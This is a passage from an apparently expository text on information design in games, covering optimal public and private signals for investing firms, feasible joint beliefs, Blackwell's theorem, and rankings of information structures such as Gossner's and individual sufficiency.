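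- If the firms always invest together, r_B = p_B. The condition becomes 0.9p_B ≤ 0.65, and the highest bad-state investment rate is 0.722.
- If the recommendations are independent in Bad, r_B = p_B². The highest rate is the smaller root of 0.1p_B² − p_B + 0.65 = 0, which is 0.699.
- If the recommendations overlap as little as possible, r_B = 2p_B − 1. The condition becomes 0.8p_B ≤ 0.55, and the highest rate is 0.6875.

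No information structure can do better than 0.722, because r_B cannot exceed p_B. Arieli and Babichenko extend their result for supermodular objectives to agents whose payoffs depend on each other's actions.

All three figures assume best-case selection. After the best public recommendation, the firms' belief b is 0.419, the upper end of the middle band, so they could also both stay out. The private versions have the same weakness. A firm told to invest would stay out if it expected the other to stay out regardless, because p_B is above 0.55 in each case. The firms would be sure to invest without the bonus at any rate below 0.55, so higher rates depend on each firm expecting the other to follow its recommendation.

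Now suppose that investing together costs each firm 0.05 instead of earning it 0.1, perhaps because the firms compete for the same customers. The actions are then strategic substitutes, and the condition becomes

p_B ≤ 0.50 − 0.05r_B.

Overlap now makes the condition harder to satisfy. With a public signal, the highest rate is 0.50/1.05, or 0.476. With private signals, the government can recommend investing to exactly one firm in Bad, chosen by a coin toss, which makes r_B 0 and the rate 0.50.

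| Coupling in Bad | r_B | Highest p_B, joint term 0.1 | Highest p_B, joint term −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together (public) | p_B | 0.722 | 0.476 |
| Independent | p_B² | 0.699 | 0.488 |
| As little overlap as possible | max(0, 2p_B − 1) | 0.6875 | 0.50 |

In their survey, Bergemann and Morris work out the best rule for either sign of the joint term and conclude that, in general, complementarity favours public signals and substitutability favours private ones. The differences in this example are small because the joint term is small. Equilibrium selection also poses little difficulty in the substitutes case. A firm told to stay out knows that the state is Bad and will certainly stay out. Given this, the other firm strictly prefers to follow a recommendation to invest when the rate is just below 0.50, so following the recommendations is the only equilibrium.

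### Wanting correlation for itself

The governments in the last table do not care whether the firms invest together. They seek or avoid correlation only because it affects obedience. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental preference over correlation. They contrast it with an intrinsic preference, where the designer cares about correlation directly, as the governments with V₂ above or below 2V₁ did.

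Another instrumental case comes from work by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva. A manager cares only about what a worker does. The worker wants to match a supervisor's action, and the supervisor cares only about the state. The manager still informs the supervisor, in a way that correlates the two actions, because this makes the worker easier to persuade.

The two motives can conflict. Suppose that investing together again earns a bonus of 0.1, but the government wants at least one firm to invest and does not care about the second. With a public signal it succeeds in Bad at most 72.2 per cent of the time. Bergemann and Morris give a private rule that always succeeds. Both firms hear "invest" in Good, and a coin toss decides which one hears it in Bad. This rule gives up the bonus in Bad, but a firm still strictly prefers to follow a recommendation to invest, because the left-hand side of the obedience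 condition is 0.15 when p_B = 0.5 and r_B = 0. In the opposite conflict, investing together lowers payoffs by 0.05 and the government values only joint investment. It should then use a public signal, which achieves a rate of 0.476, because the private rule that achieves 0.50 never has both firms investing in Bad.

A designer who cares only about the agents' payoffs may also withhold information. Bergemann and Morris show this by giving each firm an extra benefit z when the other invests. Neither firm controls the other's choice, so z does not affect obedience. With the 0.1 bonus, each firm's average payoff in Bad under a public signal is (z − 0.9)p_B. A benevolent government therefore tells the firms the state if z is below 0.9. When z is above 0.9, each firm gains more from the other's mistake than it loses from its own, so the government chooses the forecast that misleads them as often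 as obedience permits. With only one agent, a designer who shares the agent's interests can never do better than reveal everything.

Firms can also benefit from private signals when their outputs are strategic substitutes. Bergemann and Morris describe their earlier analysis of a market in which many firms choose quantities without knowing demand, and a hypothetical designer chooses the firms' information to maximize industry profit. Total output should follow demand, but each firm wants to produce more when the others produce less. For some parameters, the designer does best by giving each firm its own signal of demand, with noise that is independent across firms.

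### Which joint beliefs are possible

So far the designer has coupled recommendations within each state. Coupling beliefs in the same way, by choosing how often each agent holds each belief and then which beliefs occur together, can produce a distribution that no information structure could generate.

Suppose Good and Bad are equally likely. Half the time agent 1 assigns probability 0.8 to Good and agent 2 assigns 0.2, and half the time it is the other way round. Each agent's beliefs average to 0.5, so each marginal is Bayes plausible. But these beliefs cannot come from a common prior, because agent 1 believes 0.8 in exactly the cases where agent 2 believes 0.2, and under a common prior Good has a single probability in those cases. This is an instance of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem (1976), which implies that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of beliefs that differ.

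In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) work out how much such agents must agree. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give the answer for this example. An agent who correctly assigns probability 0.8 to Good half the time must hold that belief with probability 0.8 in Good and 0.2 in Bad. In Good, both agents therefore hold it with probability at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. In Bad, by the same calculation, both assign probability 0.2 to Good with probability at least 0.6, so the agents must agree at least 60 per cent of the time.

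If the two possible beliefs are r and 1 − r, with r above 1/2, the minimum probability that the agents agree is 2r − 1. At r = 3/4 it is 1/2, so each agent can learn something about the state and nothing about the other's belief. At r = 2/3 it is 1/3, so an agent who believes 2/3 may think it twice as likely that the other believes 1/3 as that they agree. The agents' beliefs can therefore be negatively correlated even though both are learning about the same state. Arieli and colleagues suggest that a consultancy with competing clients might want the clients' beliefs to be independent, so that no client can guess what another has heard. They also prove that if each agent's belief follows the same informative distribution, the beliefs cannot all be independent once there are enough agents.

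For two agents and two states, there is an exact test, which Arieli and colleagues credit to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995). Let P be the proposed joint distribution of the beliefs x₁ and x₂ in Good, and let A₁ and A₂ be any sets of beliefs. P is feasible, meaning that some information structure produces it, if and only if every choice of A₁ and A₂ satisfies

P(x₁ in A₁, x₂ not in A₂) ≥ E[x₁; x₁ in A₁] − E[x₂; x₂ in A₂] ≥ −P(x₁ not in A₁, x₂ in A₂).

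Here E[x₁; x₁ in A₁] is the average of x₁ over the cases where x₁ is in A₁, multiplied by the probability of those cases. If beliefs are correct, it equals the probability that the state is Good and x₁ is in A₁. The first inequality therefore requires that this probability exceed the probability that the state is Good and x₂ is in A₂ by no more than the probability that x₁ is in A₁ and x₂ is not in A₂. In the example, let A₁ contain only 0.8 and A₂ only 0.2. The middle expression is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, but the probability on the left is 0, so the test fails.

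The test can also be interpreted in terms of trade in an asset that pays 1 in Good and 0 in Bad. In the example, a mediator who knows both agents' beliefs could always buy the asset from one agent for 0.2 and sell it to the other for 0.8. The mediator would make 0.6 every time, which is impossible if both agents' beliefs are correct, because each agent expects to break even at these prices.

For more than two agents, it is not enough to test every pair. Arieli and colleagues show that a joint distribution is feasible exactly when no such trading scheme guarantees the mediator a profit on average. In a scheme, the mediator sells each agent i a quantity aᵢ(xᵢ) between −1 and 1 at the price xᵢ, where a negative quantity is a purchase. The condition is that, for every scheme,

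E[Σ aᵢ(xᵢ)xᵢ − max{0, Σ aᵢ(xᵢ)}] ≤ 0.

The first sum is what the mediator receives, and the second term is the most the mediator could lose by supplying any units the agents do not supply. The paper applies the condition to three agents whose beliefs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any two of them pass the test for pairs. But if the mediator sells a unit to each agent whose belief is above 2/3 and buys one from each whose belief is below 1/3, average receipts are 6/9 and the greatest possible average loss is 5/9. The mediator's average profit is therefore at least 1/9, so no information structure can produce this joint distribution of beliefs.

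These restrictions disappear if the designer specifies beliefs separately for each state, as *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) does in one version of the problem. Once each agent holds each belief with the right probability in Good and in Bad, any coupling within the states is possible. The designer could choose any coupling in the example too, but with marginals of 0.8 and 0.2, the agents could not disagree all the time in either state.

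Feasibility limits how much a designer can gain by making agents' beliefs differ. Arieli and colleagues consider a sender who wants to maximize the average squared difference between two agents' beliefs. If Good has prior probability p, the most the sender can achieve is p(1 − p), by telling one agent the state and the other nothing. For the cubed difference at p = 1/2, this policy yields 1/8, but the sender can get about 0.148 with a policy that tells neither agent the state in Good and tells one agent, chosen by a coin toss, in Bad. Bergemann and Morris used the same information structure to ensure that at least one firm invests.

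Optimal belief distributions can be much more complicated than either of these. Two beliefs are always enough with one agent and two states, but Arieli and colleagues find that with two agents, an optimal distribution for some sender objectives involves infinitely many beliefs.

### Private information first, then a public signal

In the investment game with the bonus, a designer who works with beliefs has to specify the agents' whole hierarchy of beliefs, not only their beliefs about the state. Arieli and colleagues explain that feasibility in this setting amounts to consistency, meaning that all the agents' beliefs, at every level, must come from one common prior by Bayes' rule. They attribute this characterization to *On Information Design in Games* by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, which also shows how to recover a concave envelope.

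Their method separates the public and private parts of an information structure. The public part is everything that is common knowledge once the signals arrive. Given that part, the agents share a belief μ about the state, and the rest of their information is private. The designer can then proceed in two steps.

1. For each shared belief μ, find the best private information for agents who start from μ. Call the designer's payoff w(μ).
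2. Choose a public signal that spreads the shared belief around the prior so as to maximize the average of w. The best average is the height of the concave envelope of w at the prior.

With a single agent, the first step is unnecessary because anything the agent knows is common knowledge, and the second step is Kamenica and Gentzkow's method. Mathevet and colleagues show that the representation holds under various solution concepts and rules for selecting equilibria, including the worst-case rule, which they use to solve an investment game.

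In the two-firm example with the 0.1 bonus, the public step alone gives the government its highest payoff. The government's payoff is the average share of firms that invest, and b is the firms' shared belief that the state is Bad. Without private information, the payoff under best-case selection is 1 up to b = 0.419 and 0 beyond it. A public signal that moves the shared belief to either 0.419 or 1 yields 0.5/(1 − 0.419), or 0.861, at the prior, which is the average of 1 in Good and 0.722 in Bad. Independent private recommendations at the prior yield only 0.849, the average of 1 and 0.699. Private recommendations that nearly always coincide can come arbitrarily close to 0.861 but cannot exceed it.

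When investing together costs 0.05, the government needs only the private step. A public signal alone yields 0.738 at the prior, while the private rule with the coin toss yields 0.75. Repeating the calculation for other shared beliefs shows that w is 1 up to b = 0.323, falls linearly to 0.75 at b = 0.5, and then falls slightly more steeply to 0 at b = 1. Because w is already concave, its envelope is w itself, and the government gains nothing from adding a public announcement.

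## Whether better information enlarges or shrinks the set of equilibria

So far the two firms have known only the prior and what the government told them. Real firms also have their own information, from sales figures or paid analysts. Better information of this kind enlarges the set of possible outcomes by letting a firm fit its actions more closely to the state, but it also shrinks the set by making the firm harder to mislead. Economists have ranked information structures by each of these effects.

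### One agent

Suppose a single firm receives a signal that reads "good" or "bad" and matches the state with probability q, its accuracy. Take a signal of accuracy 0.9 and reverse its reading at random one time in four, whatever the state. The new signal is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. It is a garbling of the original, meaning that it adds noise that does not depend on the state. In general, a signal with probabilities π′ is a garbling of one with probabilities π if there are numbers κ(t′ | t) such that, for every t′ and θ,

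π′(t′ | θ) = Σ κ(t′ | t) π(t | θ),

where the sum runs over the original signals t, and κ gives the chance that noise turns t into t′.

David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that three ways of comparing signals agree when the numbers of states and signals are finite. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, and Bergemann and Morris in their survey both review the result. The following statements about signals S and S′ are equivalent:

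- S′ is a garbling of S.
- In every decision problem, an agent with S can produce any joint distribution of states and actions that an agent with S′ can produce.
- In every decision problem, an agent who acts optimally expects at least as high a payoff with S as with S′.

If the firm invests with probability x after "good" and y after "bad", it invests with probability p_G = qx + (1 − q)y in Good and p_B = (1 − q)x + qy in Bad. The possible pairs (p_B, p_G) fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (1 − q, q) and (q, 1 − q). The parallelogram for q = 0.7 lies inside the one for q = 0.9, because a firm with the more accurate signal can reproduce the less accurate one by randomly reversing its reading one time in four. The more accurate signal therefore gives the firm more options, which cannot lower its best payoff. Investing only after "good" yields ½(1.55q − 1), which is 0.0425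 at q = 0.7 and 0.1975 at q = 0.9.

It is harder to prove that S′ must be a garbling of S if the agent does at least as well with S in every decision problem. If S′ allows some outcome that S does not, that outcome lies outside the convex set of outcomes possible with S. A hyperplane then separates the outcome from the set, and its coefficients give the payoffs for a decision problem in which the agent does better with S′.

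Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked because neither is a garbling of the other. For example, the forecast with f = 1/2, which is always "high" in Good and "high" half the time in Bad, is worth ½(0.55 − 0.5) = 0.025 to the firm, while a signal of accuracy 0.7 is worth 0.0425. If investing in Good paid 0.9 instead of 0.55, the forecast would be worth more than the other signal, 0.2 compared with 0.165.

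### Better information that makes everyone worse off

An agent acting alone can ignore a signal and be no worse off than without it. In a game, the other players respond to what they think an agent knows, and the agent cannot commit to ignoring the signal. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2; if they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

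When neither player knows the colour, player 2 does best to name the colour player 1 didn't, since an even chance of $6 is worth more than an even chance of $2. Each player expects $3. If both see the card first, player 2 names the true colour whatever player 1 has said, so player 1 names it too, and each gets $2. Both would prefer that neither had looked. But an agreement to name different colours would fail, because the player assigned the wrong colour would get nothing by sticking to the agreement.

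Economists call such losses the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer (1971), and usually illustrate them with insurance. Suppose the weather will give one of two farmers a crop of 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances, and each farmer's utility is the square root of consumption. If they agree in advance to share, each consumes 50 and has a utility of about 7.07. If a public forecast reveals the weather before they can agree, the farmer who will have the crop refuses to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5.

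A better public signal can also hurt the two investing firms if each benefits enough when the other invests, as in the case of the benevolent government. If each firm gets 1 on top of its usual payoff when the other invests, it expects 0.825 under full information but 0.85 under the forecast with f = 1/2, which is a garbling of full information. Each structure has only one equilibrium, so equilibrium selection does not explain the loss. Public signals can also lower welfare in the beauty-contest model, where people rely on them too heavily because others do.

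Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. *Value-Based Distance Between The Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2024) explains that a player in such a game is better off when that player's own information improves or the opponent's gets worse. In a finite zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and a player who gets extra information can still guarantee that payoff in the same way as before.

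Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, shows that structure S is better than S′ for player 1 in every finite zero-sum game if and only if one can garble player 1's signals in S, and player 2's signals in S′, to produce the same structure. Higher-order beliefs also matter less when interests are opposed. Gensbittel and colleagues show that if both players are very likely to be nearly certain of the state, the value of any zero-sum game with bounded payoffs is close to its value when the state is public. Players can benefit from common knowledge only if their interests are partly aligned, as they are in coordination games.

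### How information adds and removes equilibria

The two-depositor example shows both effects at once. Let the bank's health θ be 3/2 or −1/2 with equal probability. If the depositors learn nothing, they act on the average, 1/2, and there are three equilibria: both stay, both run, or each stays with probability 1/2. If both learn θ, the only equilibrium is for both to stay when θ = 3/2 and run when θ = −1/2.

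The informed depositors can make their actions depend on θ, which the uninformed ones could not do without evidence about it. Bergemann and Morris call this the feasibility effect. The same information removes all three of the old equilibria through the incentive effect. Staying was worthwhile at an average of 1/2, but a depositor who knows that θ is −1/2 will not stay. The two sets of equilibrium outcomes do not overlap, so neither is larger in the sense of containing the other.

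Counting equilibria would be misleading here because the set shrinks from three to one while each depositor's expected payoff rises from at most 0.5 to 0.75.

### Structures that preserve every old equilibrium

One way to rank information structures is by the equilibrium outcomes they allow. Gossner (1996; final version 2000), in *Comparison of information structures*, calls structure L richer than structure J if, in every game, each equilibrium outcome with J is also an equilibrium outcome with L. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, point out that Gossner's games involve no uncertainty about payoffs, so signals only help players to coordinate. Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024), in *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, prove a version for finite games with uncertain states.

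In both settings, L is richer than J exactly when players can faithfully reproduce J from L. Each player must be able to turn its signal in L into a signal in J, using only private randomization, so that the new signals have the same joint distribution with the state as in J. This condition alone describes a garbling of each player's information. Faithful reproduction also requires that, once a player has produced its new signal, the original must give it no further information about the state or the others' new signals.

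If this holds, the players can simulate J and follow any of its equilibrium strategies. Nobody gains by acting on the original signal instead, since it contains no further evidence about the state or about what the others will do. Every equilibrium outcome under J is therefore also an equilibrium outcome under L.

For the converse, Brooks and colleagues build a finite game in which each player reports a signal from J. A report is optimal only if the player's beliefs about the state and the others' reports exactly match those that go with that signal in J. Otherwise, one of a set of extra actions gives a slightly higher payoff. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under J. If its outcome is also an equilibrium outcome under L, the players must hold exactly these beliefs when they report, so they are faithfully reproducing J. Gossner's earlier proof needs an extra step with limits because its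 game rewards stated beliefs with a logarithmic score and allows infinitely negative payoffs.

A coin toss that both depositors see, unrelated to the bank, is richer than no signal. They can ignore it, so all the old equilibria survive. When they know that θ is 1/2, they can also both stay if it lands heads and both run if it lands tails. A public report of whether θ is 3/2 or −1/2 is not richer than no signal, because a depositor can't be counted on to ignore a report that the bank is failing.

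Signals can carry information about the state and still pass Gossner's test. In an example from Brooks and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of two players sees a signal of 0 or 1. The signals are equal in state 0 and different in state 1, and all pairs consistent with the state are equally likely. Together the signals reveal the state, but either signal alone reveals nothing about the state or the other signal. A player who expects the other to ignore its signal therefore has no reason to use its own, so every equilibrium outcome without signals remains. The signals can also add an outcome. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if their actions match in state 0 or differ in state 1, and 0 otherwise. Without signals they get 1/2 on average, but with signals there is also an equilibrium in which both play their signals and always get 1.

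Players may be willing to ignore their signals completely but not to add partial noise to them. Suppose player 2 plays its signal, while player 1 plays a noisy version of its own, which keeps every 1 but changes a 0 to a 1 with probability 1/4. If player 1 had received only the noisy signal, playing 1 after seeing a 1 would succeed with probability 4/5. But player 1 can see the original signal. When it is 0, playing 1 is certain to fail, so player 1 will not add the noise.

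A richer information structure may not be more desirable, because it can add bad equilibria. Lagziel and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard to compare two sources of public information, such as weather forecasters. One source dominates another if, for every game and every announcement rule the other could use, the first has a rule that leads to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. They hold the players' private information fixed and allow random announcements. If the only event that this private information ever makes common knowledge is the whole set of states, one source dominates another exactly when it can tell apart every pair of states that the other can.

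### Players with a common interest

If all players always have the same payoff, feasibility and incentives don't conflict in the best equilibrium. A plan that maximizes the common payoff must be an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one player would raise that payoff above its maximum. The best equilibrium payoff therefore depends only on which plans the players' signals allow. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) used this to extend Blackwell's theorem to common-interest games. They showed that one information structure has a best equilibrium payoff at least as high as another's in every such game if and only if a suitable garbling turns the first into the second.

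What counts as suitable depends on the equilibrium concept, because the concept determines how far players can correlate their actions. Suppose two firms each learn whether their own market is strong, and each market is strong with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Each firm then chooses one of two technical standards. Both firms get 1 if they choose different standards when both markets are strong, or the same standard when at least one market is not. Otherwise, both get 0.

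Acting alone, the two firms can succeed at most three times in four, which they achieve by always choosing the same standard. To succeed in all three cases where at least one market is weak, both firms must use a single standard whatever they see, and that fails when both markets are strong. Seeing a coin toss does not help, because it only selects among plans that each succeed at most three times in four.

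A mediator who sees both signals can ensure that the firms succeed every time. The mediator tosses a coin to pick firm 1's standard, then recommends the same standard or the other one to firm 2, as required. Whatever the signals are, each firm is equally likely to receive either recommendation, so it learns nothing from it about the other firm's market.

If the firms receive these recommendations as signals in addition to their original ones, the best payoff in a Nash equilibrium without a mediator rises from 3/4 to 1. If the equilibrium concept includes such a mediator, the best payoff is 1 with or without the added signals, since the mediator can supply the recommendations. A ranking of information structures for the mediated concept must therefore allow garblings that correlate the players' new signals in this way, while the ranking for Nash equilibrium must exclude them.

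### Structures that impose more obedience conditions

When a designer can give players any additional information, the players' own signals no longer limit which outcomes are feasible. These signals still constrain incentives, because the designer cannot remove what players already know. Better information for the players can therefore shrink the set of Bayes correlated equilibria but not enlarge it. Bergemann and Morris identify the corresponding ranking of information structures, which they call individual sufficiency.

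The definition starts with a combined structure. Given structures S and S′, imagine that each agent i receives a pair of signals, tᵢ from S and tᵢ′ from S′. The joint distribution of all the tᵢ in each state must be the one in S, and that of all the tᵢ′ must be the one in S′. The link between the two sets of signals is free, so there are usually many combined structures. S is individually sufficient for S′ if in at least one of them

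Pr(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = Pr(tᵢ′ | tᵢ) for every agent i.

An agent who knows its signal in S learns nothing more about the state or the other agents' signals in S from its signal in S′.

With one agent, comparing information structures reduces to Blackwell's garbling. A combination of two signals passes the test if the weaker signal adds no evidence about the state once the agent knows the stronger one. If signals of accuracy 0.9 and 0.7 are drawn independently in each state, the weaker one still adds evidence, so this combination fails. If the weaker signal is instead made by reversing the stronger one at random a quarter of the time, its accuracy is still 0.7 but it adds no evidence, so the combination passes.

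Bergemann and Morris prove that an information structure S is individually sufficient for another structure S′ if and only if, in every game, the Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes under S are a subset of those under S′. Better information in this sense can therefore shrink the set of equilibrium outcomes but not enlarge it.

1. Take an obedient rule for agents whose signals come from S. Give the agents signals from S′ instead, and let the designer draw the missing signals from S according to the combined structure.
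2. Let the designer recommend the actions that the old rule prescribes for these drawn signals. The distribution of states and actions is unchanged.
3. Consider an agent who knows tᵢ′ and its recommendation. If it also knew tᵢ, then tᵢ′ would be irrelevant and it would obey, as before. It does not know tᵢ, so its gain from obeying is an average of gains that are zero or more.

To prove the converse, one can use a game like that of Brooks and colleagues, in which a report is optimal only at one exact belief. Let the reports be signals from S. If agents with signals from S′ obey recommendations that reproduce honest reporting under S, their own signals must add nothing to the recommendations, so together the two form exactly the combined structure that individual sufficiency requires.

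Signals can tell players more as a group without making any of them better informed individually. When the state is revealed only by whether the players' signals are equal, each player alone knows no more about it than a player with no signal. Each assigns probability 1/2 to each state, is certain that the others do too, and so on at every level of belief. This information structure and one with no signals are therefore individually sufficient for each other. Bergemann and Morris show that two structures have this relationship exactly when they lead to the same beliefs and higher-order beliefs about the state.

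### How a firm's own signal limits the government

The effect on a single firm is easy to calculate. Suppose the firm has its own signal of accuracy q, and the government can condition its recommendation on that signal as well as on the state. To maximize investment, it always recommends investing in Good. In Bad, let p_g and p_b be the probabilities that it recommends investing when the firm's signal is "good" and "bad". The firm obeys if

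(1 − q)p_g ≤ 0.55q and q p_b ≤ 0.55(1 − q).

At q = 0.6, the highest possible values are p_g = 0.825 and p_b = 0.367. The bad-state investment rate is 0.4 × 0.825 + 0.6 × 0.367 = 0.55, the same as for a firm with no signal. The government misleads the firm more often when the firm's signal is wrong and less often when it is right, and the two changes cancel.

They stop cancelling once p_g reaches 1, at q = 1/1.55, or about 0.645. Beyond that accuracy, the firm would invest after "good" without any advice, and the government cannot raise the probability of recommending investment above 1. The highest rate is then (1 − q) + 0.55(1 − q) = 1.55(1 − q).

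| Accuracy q of the firm's signal | Value of the signal without advice | Highest bad-state investment rate | Lowest good-state investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0425 | 0.465 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.436 |
| 0.9 | 0.1975 | 0.155 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows what a government hostile to investment could achieve. Bergemann and Morris derive the lower limit q − (1 − q)/0.55, or 0 if that is negative. When a firm has a good signal of its own, a government finds it as hard to discourage investment as to encourage it.

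Blackwell's measure of value explains the third column. The firm could disregard the government and use its own signal, so any obedient rule must give it at least what that signal is worth. When the firm always invests in Good, its payoff is ½(0.55 − p_B), so the highest p_B is 0.55 minus twice the value of its signal. At an accuracy of 0.6, the firm would stay out after either reading, so its signal is worth nothing to it and does not restrict the government.

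With two firms, a less accurate signal can be enough to restrict the government. Suppose both firms see the same signal of accuracy q and earn the bonus of 0.1 for investing together. At q = 0.6, their belief in Bad after "good" is 0.4, in the middle band where both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Under best-case selection, they invest after "good" without advice. The government's highest bad-state rate falls from 0.722 to 0.689, although a signal this weak would not restrict the government with a single firm. The highest rate is 0.517 at q = 0.7 and 0.172 at q = 0.9.

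Analysts can use these limits to infer what firms know. If a single firm with these payoffs invests half the time in Bad, its signal must be less than 0.7 accurate, because an accuracy of 0.7 would limit that share to 0.465. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) uses individual sufficiency to order the minimum levels of information that it tests. If behaviour rules out one level, it also rules out every level that is individually sufficient for it.

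### Whether the rankings conflict

Gossner's ranking and individual sufficiency never contradict each other, even though a richer structure has more equilibrium outcomes and an individually sufficient one has fewer. Whenever Gossner's ranking places one structure above another, individual sufficiency treats them as equal. To see why, suppose that players can faithfully reproduce J from L. They make their signals in J by adding private noise to those in L, so L is individually sufficient for J. Faithful reproduction also requires that the original signal add no information once a player has the new one, so J is individually sufficient for L.

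| Comparison with no signal | Gossner's ranking | Individual sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss | coin toss is richer | equal |
| Signals that reveal the state only together | signals are richer | equal |
| Public report of the state | no ranking | report is more informative |

A change in information is therefore guaranteed to preserve existing equilibria in every game only if it leaves players' beliefs about the state, including all higher-order beliefs, unchanged. Richer structures then differ from poorer ones in how well they let players correlate their actions. Any other improvement in information removes an equilibrium outcome in some game, although it may add outcomes in the game being studied.

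The two rankings differ because Gossner's assumes that the players have only the signals in the structure, while individual sufficiency allows them to know more. In common-interest games, individual sufficiency can also describe an expansion. Bergemann and Morris (2014), in *The Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, show that the same ranking governs which outcomes are feasible when no additional information about the state is available. Neither ranking isolates how similar the players' signals are, which requires holding the accuracy of each player's signal fixed.

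An analyst may also want to limit how much players could know. Brooks and colleagues show that for suitable sets of information structures, an outcome can arise in equilibrium exactly when it is obedient and feasible under some structure in the set. For every structure in the set and every garbling of the players' individual signals, the set must contain some structure from which the players can faithfully reproduce the garbled signals. A maximum on information then removes outcomes by making them infeasible, while a minimum removes them by adding obedience conditions.

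Brooks and colleagues illustrate the maximum with two players who may attack in one of two equally likely states. Attacking alone gives a payoff of 0.75 in the good state and −1.25 in the bad one, and each payoff is 0.5 lower if both attack. With no information about the state, neither attacks. With no limit on information, both can attack with probability up to 4/7. They measure how much actions reveal about the state by the total absolute difference between the joint distribution of actions and state and the distribution that would result if the two were independent. This measure is 6/7 when the probability that both attack is 4/7. If the measure can be at most 3/7, the highest probability that both attack falls to 2/7.

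## Making signals more alike without making them more accurate

People can learn more about each other's information without learning more about the state. Suppose two depositors who used to read different newspapers start reading the same one, and all the newspapers are equally reliable. Each knows as much about the bank as before, but can better guess what the other has read. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar study such changes in *Similarity of Information in Games*, partly because recommendation algorithms now show many people the same content. They keep each player's own distribution of signals fixed and change only the coupling, which is how the players' signals are jointly distributed. A change in coupling has the same effect on the set of equilibria whether a designer chose it or it happened by accident.

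### Why correlation is the wrong measure

Suppose each of two depositors receives a signal L, M or H, each with probability 1/3. A depositor with L always runs, and one with H never does. A depositor with M runs if the other runs with probability at least c. If both depositors follow the same rule, there can be either a larger run, in which those with L or M run, or a smaller run, in which only those with L do.

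If the signals are independent, an M type expects the other player to run with probability 0.667 in the larger run and 0.333 in the smaller one. The larger run is therefore an equilibrium if c is at most 0.667, and the smaller run is an equilibrium if c is at least 0.333. Both are equilibria at c = 0.6.

We now add 1/9 to the probability that both depositors receive L, and 1/18 to the probability of each of the pairs MH and HM. We subtract 1/18 from the probability of each of LM, ML, LH and HL. Every row and column of the new joint distribution still adds up to 6/18, so each depositor receives each signal as often as before.

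| Depositor 1's signal | Depositor 2 has L | Depositor 2 has M | Depositor 2 has H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| M | 1/18 | 2/18 | 3/18 |
| H | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |

If the signals count as −1, 0 and 1, their correlation has risen from 0 to 1/3, yet the larger run is no longer an equilibrium at c = 0.6. An M type now believes that the other depositor has H with probability 0.5, so in the larger run it expects the other to run with probability only 0.5 and would rather stay. The correlation rose mainly because L types became better at predicting each other, but L types run anyway. The larger run depends on M types, who have become more likely to face someone who stays.

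Another change to the independent signals raises the probability of each matching pair (LL, MM and HH) from 1/9 to 1/6 and cuts that of every other pair to 1/12. In the larger run, an M type then expects the other to run with probability 0.75. At c = 0.7 this makes the larger run an equilibrium, which it was not with independent signals, even though the correlation is only 1/4.

| Joint distribution | Correlation | M type's estimate, larger run | M type's estimate, smaller run | Both runs are equilibria if c is between |
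|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| More weight on LL, MH and HM | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 and 0.5 |
| More weight on matching pairs | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

The change with the higher correlation lowers both ends of the range in the last column by the same amount. Putting more weight on matching pairs lowers the bottom of the range and raises the top.

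A known weakness of the correlation coefficient is that it depends on the numbers attached to the signals. In *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, Meyer and Strulovici (2011) compare two distributions over low, middle and high values. In the first, the pairs (low, middle), (middle, low), (middle, middle) and (high, high) are equally likely. In the second, the equally likely pairs are (low, low), (middle, middle), (middle, high) and (high, middle). The first has the higher correlation if the middle value is below the midpoint between low and high, and the second does if it is above.

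Economists avoid this problem with orders that use only the ranking of the values. In the supermodular order, a first distribution is above a second if every supermodular function has at least as high an average under the first. Meyer and Strulovici explain a simpler test for two variables with fixed marginals. For any pair of thresholds, one for each variable, the probability that both variables fall at or below their thresholds must be at least as high under the first distribution as under the second.

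The change that ended the larger run passes this test too. The probability that both depositors have L rises from 2/18 to 4/18. The probability that depositor 1 has L and depositor 2 has L or M rises from 4/18 to 5/18, and the probability that neither has H stays at 8/18. The correlation would therefore rise for any numerical values of the signals that keep M between L and H. The supermodular order fails here because it measures how often both signals are low or both are high, whereas the choice of a depositor with signal M depends on which signals the other is likely to have in that case.

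### Concentration along the diagonal

Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar therefore define similarity through these conditional beliefs. Let F be a joint distribution that stays the same if the players exchange names, and let F_s(K) be the probability that a player with signal s gives to another player's signal being in the set K. Distribution F has more concentration along the diagonal (CAD) than G if the two have the same marginals and, for every signal s,

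F_s({s}) ≥ G_s({s}), and F_s({s′}) ≤ G_s({s′}) for every other signal s′.

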